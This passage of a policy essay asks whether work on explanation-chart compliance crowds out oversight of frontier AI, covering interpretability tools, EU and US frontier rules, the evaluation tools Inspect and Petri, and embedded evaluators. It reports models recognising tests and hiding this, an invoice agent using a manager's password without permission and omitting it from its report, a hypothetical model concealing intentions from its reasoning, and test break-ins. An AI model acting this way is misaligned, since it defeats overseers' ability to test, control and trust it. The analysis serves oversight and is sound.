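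Two of the leading teams have since turned to more limited goals. Google DeepMind's researchers announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems on which they could measure progress. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says his team spent most of 2024 on *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to read. These tools were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but simpler methods worked better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect.

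Nanda's favourite example of useful work concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model appeared to behave perfectly in Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions), but it had recognised that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on a prompt describing a test with that on a prompt describing a real user, and subtracted the difference. The model then seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, so the researchers could resume measuring its behaviour. They made progress on the second question without anything close to a full explanation of the model.

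On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding how models work by breaking them into interpretable components, but now prioritises research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, but the team has had more success translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases monitors for its deployed models on tools that do this, though Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

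One of these tools is the *natural language autoencoder*, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built from two copies of the model under study. It works as follows:

1. The researchers record an *activation*, a long list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at one point in a text.
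2. The first copy turns the list into a description in ordinary language.
3. The second copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the original list.
4. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt list is close to the original.

The description has to carry information about the activation, or the second copy could not rebuild it. Researchers can therefore score a description by how well the second copy rebuilds the activation, a check that a SHAP chart lacks. However, the training does not directly reward faithful or even readable descriptions, so a description could help rebuild most of the activation and still contain a false sentence.

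Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors used the tool and found cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues backed up these case studies with other methods, such as varying the prompt, because the tool's descriptions alone would not have been enough.

They also tested the tool on a deliberately misaligned model. AI agents using it were better at working out what was wrong than agents using the alternatives, and they could succeed even without seeing the misaligned model's training data. A bank could run this kind of planted-fault test on its SHAP charts, though the investigators here were AI agents, not people.

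Some researchers think the field has given up on fuller explanations too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes the common view that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He reports that ordinary design improvements made 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer of an image model easy to interpret, up from almost none. He also says that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

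Cammarata calls this an informal working hypothesis. If he is right, interpretability tools could become much more reliable. But an overseer who understood most neurons individually would still not know whether an agent will misuse a password at step 212, because that depends on how the neurons work together over a long task.

All these internal methods require access to the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code, along with trained tools for several popular open models, so outsiders can repeat the work on those models. An examiner who wanted to check a description of Claude's internal state would need Anthropic to give her access or run the test for her.

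## Whether toolkit compliance displaces work on frontier models

A SHAP chart gives an overseer little help in judging whether an AI agent will stay within its authorised task. But work on such charts stops people from finding out only if it uses up resources that work on frontier models also needs.

Suppose a regulator employs ten AI specialists, and a new rule requires it to review lenders' explanation charts. If it moves four of the ten from testing AI agents to reviewing charts, the result is *displacement*. If it charges lenders a fee and hires four more people, the two kinds of work are on *separate tracks*. If nobody at the regulator ever had the job of testing agents, because its rules cover only older models, there is a *gap by exclusion*.

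Displacement and a gap can look the same from outside because both leave too few people testing agents. But scrapping the rule on charts would free four specialists if the problem is displacement, and none if it is a gap.

| What both kinds of work might need | What would show displacement |
|---|---|
| Staff and money | A regulator moves specialists or funds from frontier testing to reviewing explanations |
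| Committee time | A standards committee delays a frontier standard to finish one on explanations |
| Legislation | Legislators treat a duty to explain outputs as if it dealt with frontier risks |
| Research | Researchers leave frontier safety to work on attribution methods |

### Staff and budgets

The EU is a good place to look for displacement because the AI Act contains both kinds of duty. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models and helps national authorities with the rest. It has separate units for "AI Safety" and "Regulation and Compliance", according to the European Commission. In 2026 the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

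Outside experts think this is too few people. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the EU's code of practice that covers the most advanced models, with a statement from the experts who led the drafting. They wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act as a whole. They had assumed the chapter would cover 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the Act's computing-power threshold could take in hundreds of models within a few years.

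Transformer's 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives causes for the shortage other than specialists being tied up with explanation work. The office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn seven figures. Hiring took months, recruits had to be EU citizens, and the office faced pressure to balance nationalities.

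Transformer compares the AI Office with the UK AI Security Institute, which had about 250 staff, some 90 of them technical, and no law to enforce. The institute may have more people for frontier models because it has no compliance work, but its advantages in funding and hiring could explain the difference on their own. It began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, and could pay more and hire from almost any country.

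The drafters of the code come closer to describing displacement. They wrote that AI Office staff constantly have to meet urgent deadlines, so "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". This suggests that routine work can crowd out frontier work inside a regulator. However, the drafters did not say which deadlines caused this, and they did not link the problem to explanation charts.

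New York will soon provide a better test of whether toolkit compliance displaces work on frontier models. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a law on frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it. The department also supervises banks and insurers, so it could be judging a lender's SHAP charts and a frontier developer's risk assessments at the same time.

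The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* protects the new office's budget by making large frontier developers each pay a share of the cost of administering the Act. But it doesn't protect staff time, and a department with few AI experts might lend the office's staff to whichever team has the nearest deadline. After a year or two, legislators could ask how many of the office's specialists came from bank supervision, whether the department replaced them there, and how much time each spent on frontier models.

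### Committees and research

The European Commission never asked JTC 21, the European standards committee, for a standard for frontier models, so the committee's work on explanations has not delayed one. The Commission relied instead on the code of practice, which separate working groups drafted. The code's safety chapter was finished nine months after the Commission appointed the people who led the work. The standards on transparency and human oversight are still unfinished, three and a half years after the Commission requested them.

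This suggests that toolkit compliance and work on frontier models run on separate tracks, at least in Europe, where the frontier rules arrived first. Both could still draw on the same Commission officials, who have to follow the standards and the code.

The evidence on research is thinner. Suh and colleagues counted 18,254 papers on explainable AI, so the field absorbs a great deal of work. But many of the researchers who wrote them study medical images or credit data and might never have worked on frontier models. To show displacement, we would need to know what they would have done instead. A research funder could get some idea by tracking what people studied after they narrowly missed a grant for work on explanation methods.

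The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic recently gave up the goal of a complete explanation in favour of work with more immediate uses in safety. This is evidence against displacement, because it shows that researchers can move away from explanation when they think other work will help more. But neither team was producing SHAP charts for compliance, so the change is only weak evidence about toolkits.

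### What frontier rules ask for

The code's safety chapter and two American state laws deal with frontier models directly. The European Commission says the chapter matters only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The state laws are California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025), and New York's RAISE Act, which uses much of the same wording.

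| Rules | Who has most of the duties | Main evidence required | Time allowed for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Companies that sign the code and provide models with "systemic risk" | Tests of the model and a detailed report to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California SB 53 | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | A published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | 15 days |
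| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | 72 hours |

None of these rules calls for SHAP, LIME or any other feature attribution method. The code's examples of suitable tests include benchmarks, attempts to make the model misbehave, and *human uplift studies*, which measure how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task. Developers must also reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms in a test. The code mentions explainability by name only once, where it lists a lack of it as a possible source of risk.

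The state laws concentrate on *catastrophic risk*, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert help with certain weapons, serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A large developer must publish how it sets danger thresholds, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its models internally.

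Legislators could have copied existing duties to explain automated decisions, but they wrote different ones for frontier models. This is the best evidence that the two are regulated on separate tracks. Bills before Congress take a similar approach. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals that would create a federal regulator and set up evaluations of frontier models, though none has become law.

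The AI Office gained powers to investigate and to enforce the European rules on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to meet binding duties. Providers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

American duties on frontier developers are less secure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that both state laws could conflict with an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI rules. If a challenge succeeded, frontier developers could lose these duties while lenders kept theirs, for reasons unrelated to explanation toolkits.

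The state laws are also a clearer example of industry practice becoming law than anything in the history of SHAP. California's legislature noted that the major developers had already "voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. It then required them because not every developer was publishing enough.

Under that approach, a developer that promises less has fewer commitments it can be penalized for breaking. In New York, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. New York reduces the problem slightly by requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, and both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But neither law sets a score that a model has to achieve.

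### An agent that falls between the rules

The invoice agent described earlier used a manager's password without permission and left this out of its report. Under the state laws, that would probably not count as a *critical safety incident*. Nobody died or was injured. The laws' provision on deception concerns a model that deceives its developer, and this agent misled the bank. Even if the agent had paid $5 million to a fraudster, the loss would be far below the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk.

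The federal guidance on bank models excludes generative and agentic AI, so it does not cover the agent either. In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In July, a note from the consultancy CRA, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), still described the request as planned.

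The agencies left out the newest systems because the technology was changing quickly, and did not suggest that SHAP or any other tool had already dealt with the risks. Stanley (2026) similarly writes in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that regulators have signalled that definitive guidance is impractical at this pace.

Regulators may have had no guidance ready for agents partly because they had spent fifteen years on guidance for statistical models, as a believer in displacement might argue. But bank guidance from those years seldom mentioned explainability, so it would be hard to blame explanation toolkits.

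The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the agencies were right to remove a framework that did not fit language models, but that not replacing it is dangerous. It predicts that examiners will still ask banks how they test and monitor agents. The state examiners' playbook and the OCC's November framework now give examiners some questions to ask.

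The exclusion also has an advantage, because a bank can't cite the April guidance's passage on "interpretability measures" to support filing a SHAP chart for a language model. Leaving a visible gap in the guidance may be safer than having a rule that an unsuitable chart appears to satisfy.

### An experiment on distraction

People have made a similar claim in the other direction, that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts the public from harms AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British.

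Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of one newspaper, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

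If the headlines about humanity's survival distracted people, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table gives the estimated effects, on a five-point scale in the first row and a ten-point scale in the others.

| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing them | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| They are likely | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| They would have a large impact | −0.42 | +0.11 |

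Only the increase of 0.18 remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051). This fall is the only sign of distraction in the table, and the third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce it.

Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay that cites the study, accepts that one worry sometimes crowds out another but says people should generally assume that claims that this is happening are false.

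That goes further than the experiment can support, especially for regulators. Participants can rate every risk highly, but a regulator has to divide a limited number of specialists between credit models and agents. Hoes and Gilardi also measured public opinion after a single set of headlines, and did not test whether concern about present harms reduces concern about frontier risks.

The study makes one route to displacement less plausible. If people can worry about two kinds of AI risk at once, passing a law on credit explanations may not make a legislator less willing to pass one on frontier models. California already has a frontier-model law in addition to the federal rules on credit refusal notices.

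A more direct experiment could give bank examiners two hours each to review the same file on an AI agent, with a polished SHAP chart added to half of the copies. Researchers could then count how many examiners in each group asked for the agent's permissions and a record of its actions. If those who saw the chart asked less often, the chart would have displaced a harder question within a single examination, even with no change in the regulator's budget.

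### Shared toolkits for frontier testing

Free software also exists for testing frontier models, such as Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute released in 2024. A tester supplies the tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a way of scoring the result, and Inspect runs the test and keeps a record. It can run a multiple-choice quiz or an exercise in which an agent tries to break into a simulated network.

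Anthropic released Petri in October 2025. In Petri, one AI model acts as an auditor, holding simulated conversations with the model under test and giving it imaginary tools. Another model scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception or seeking power. According to Anthropic's announcement, Petri came with 111 starting instructions for the auditor, and the British institute had used an early version to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

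Petri runs on Inspect, much as many commercial explanation tools run on SHAP. A shared base makes it easier for one laboratory to repeat another's test, but an error in the base could affect both results. Busy teams may also use Petri's supplied scenarios by default, without questioning them. A team that uses only those scenarios will mostly look for faults that Petri's developers thought of, and the published scenarios may be in a newer model's training data.

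One advantage of these tools over SHAP is that events can contradict their results. If a model passes every test for staying within its task and then logs into a stranger's database, the testers know they missed something. They can then add a similar scenario and rerun the test, much as IIHS did with its crash tests.

The EU code does not name Inspect or Petri, and neither do the California and New York laws in their sections on safety frameworks and risk assessments. A developer therefore can't claim that a rule required either tool. But the code could encourage developers to settle on the same software, because it favours sharing "methods and/or infrastructure" for testing and treats the use of public tools as one way to show that a result is reproducible.

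The code also defines "best practice" partly by what is accepted among the companies that provide these models. On that definition alone, a toolkit could become the standard just because it is popular. The code partly guards against this by requiring tests to be at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. Developers must also include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. A developer that ran only Petri's supplied scenarios would probably not meet these requirements, but the AI Office would need someone with enough expertise to object.

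Developers also have to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if it asks. This makes it harder to submit only flattering examples. By contrast, a bank that files a local SHAP chart can usually choose which applicant it covers.

One exemption in the code carries a risk like that of an explanation chart. A developer can skip outside evaluation of a new model for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that qualifies as a safe reference. The new model must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer also must not foresee any materially different way harm could occur, or know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk.

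Suppose a developer trains a replacement for its current model. Both models get the same scores on standard tests of hacking ability, but the replacement is much better at keeping its intentions out of its written reasoning. If the developer has not tested the replacement for that ability, it could honestly say it knew of no relevant difference. The replacement could then go without outside evaluation because its scores match, even though it needs that evaluation more.

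The exemption reasonably spares evaluators from repeating weeks of work for every minor update, which leaves them more time for new models. The AI Office could keep most of that benefit by having evaluators examine a random sample of exempt models and publishing how often they found something the scores had missed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Unless an exemption applies, the code requires developers to use qualified outside evaluators as well as their own, but there may not be enough of them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the AI Office's unit for the riskiest models as small and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as "thinner still". A shortage weakens the requirement because a developer that searches properly and finds nobody can go ahead without an outside evaluation, provided it takes the extra uncertainty into account when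 judging the risk.

Two developers have gone further than hiring evaluators for a single test. In "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit evaluator, would have access similar to its employees' access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

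OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Unlike the bank examiner, an evaluator inside a company who suspects that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test may be able to rerun the test without the clues that reveal it, or ask the people who trained the model. How far she can investigate depends on the access the company has granted. At OpenAI, following a promising lead could take her outside the agreed scope.

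Six evaluators will also have to rely on automated searches of the transcripts, and if the company's own model runs those searches, they will miss whatever it misses. They could plant a few transcripts of known misconduct among the ordinary ones and count how many the search finds.

The EU code offers stronger protection to outside evaluators who study models after release. Developers must give them free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning if available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. However, they don't have to give this access if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

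METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can compare the two companies, but a mistaken assumption at METR could also affect what people believe about both. Having four organisations at OpenAI reduces this risk if they use different methods, and disagreements between their reports may be as informative as the findings they share.

Embedded evaluators are better evidence that toolkit compliance and work on frontier models proceed separately than that compliance displaces the frontier work. Anthropic and OpenAI are looking into the harder questions about how frontier models behave without anyone having had to abandon lenders' explanation charts. However, these companies are competing with regulators for the same few experts. Transformer found that the AI Office was already losing recruits in 2025 because of low pay, and a specialist who joins an evaluator or a developer can no longer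 check its work for a regulator.

### Management certificates

A developer can also show a regulator a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI work. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one. The certificate can help a business customer find out whether a supplier assigns responsibility for risks and reviews its own procedures.

Developers could also use the certificate in frontier compliance. The California and New York laws require large developers to describe how they incorporate international standards into their safety frameworks, and the EU code says developers may be able to rely on such standards where they cover its requirements. A developer could truthfully mention the certificate under all three. The danger is that a regulator with few technical staff would find it easier to check that the certificate is still valid than to study a long report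 on how a model behaved.

Anthropic's record shows why that would be a mistake. About a year and a half after announcing its certificate, the company was investigating break-ins its models had carried out during tests, which it blamed partly on poor operational security. The certificate's auditors may have done their job properly. They were checking how the company managed its AI work, and a sound procedure for approving tests can still miss a connection to the open internet. A regulator would have learned more from the transcripts of those tests than from the certificate.
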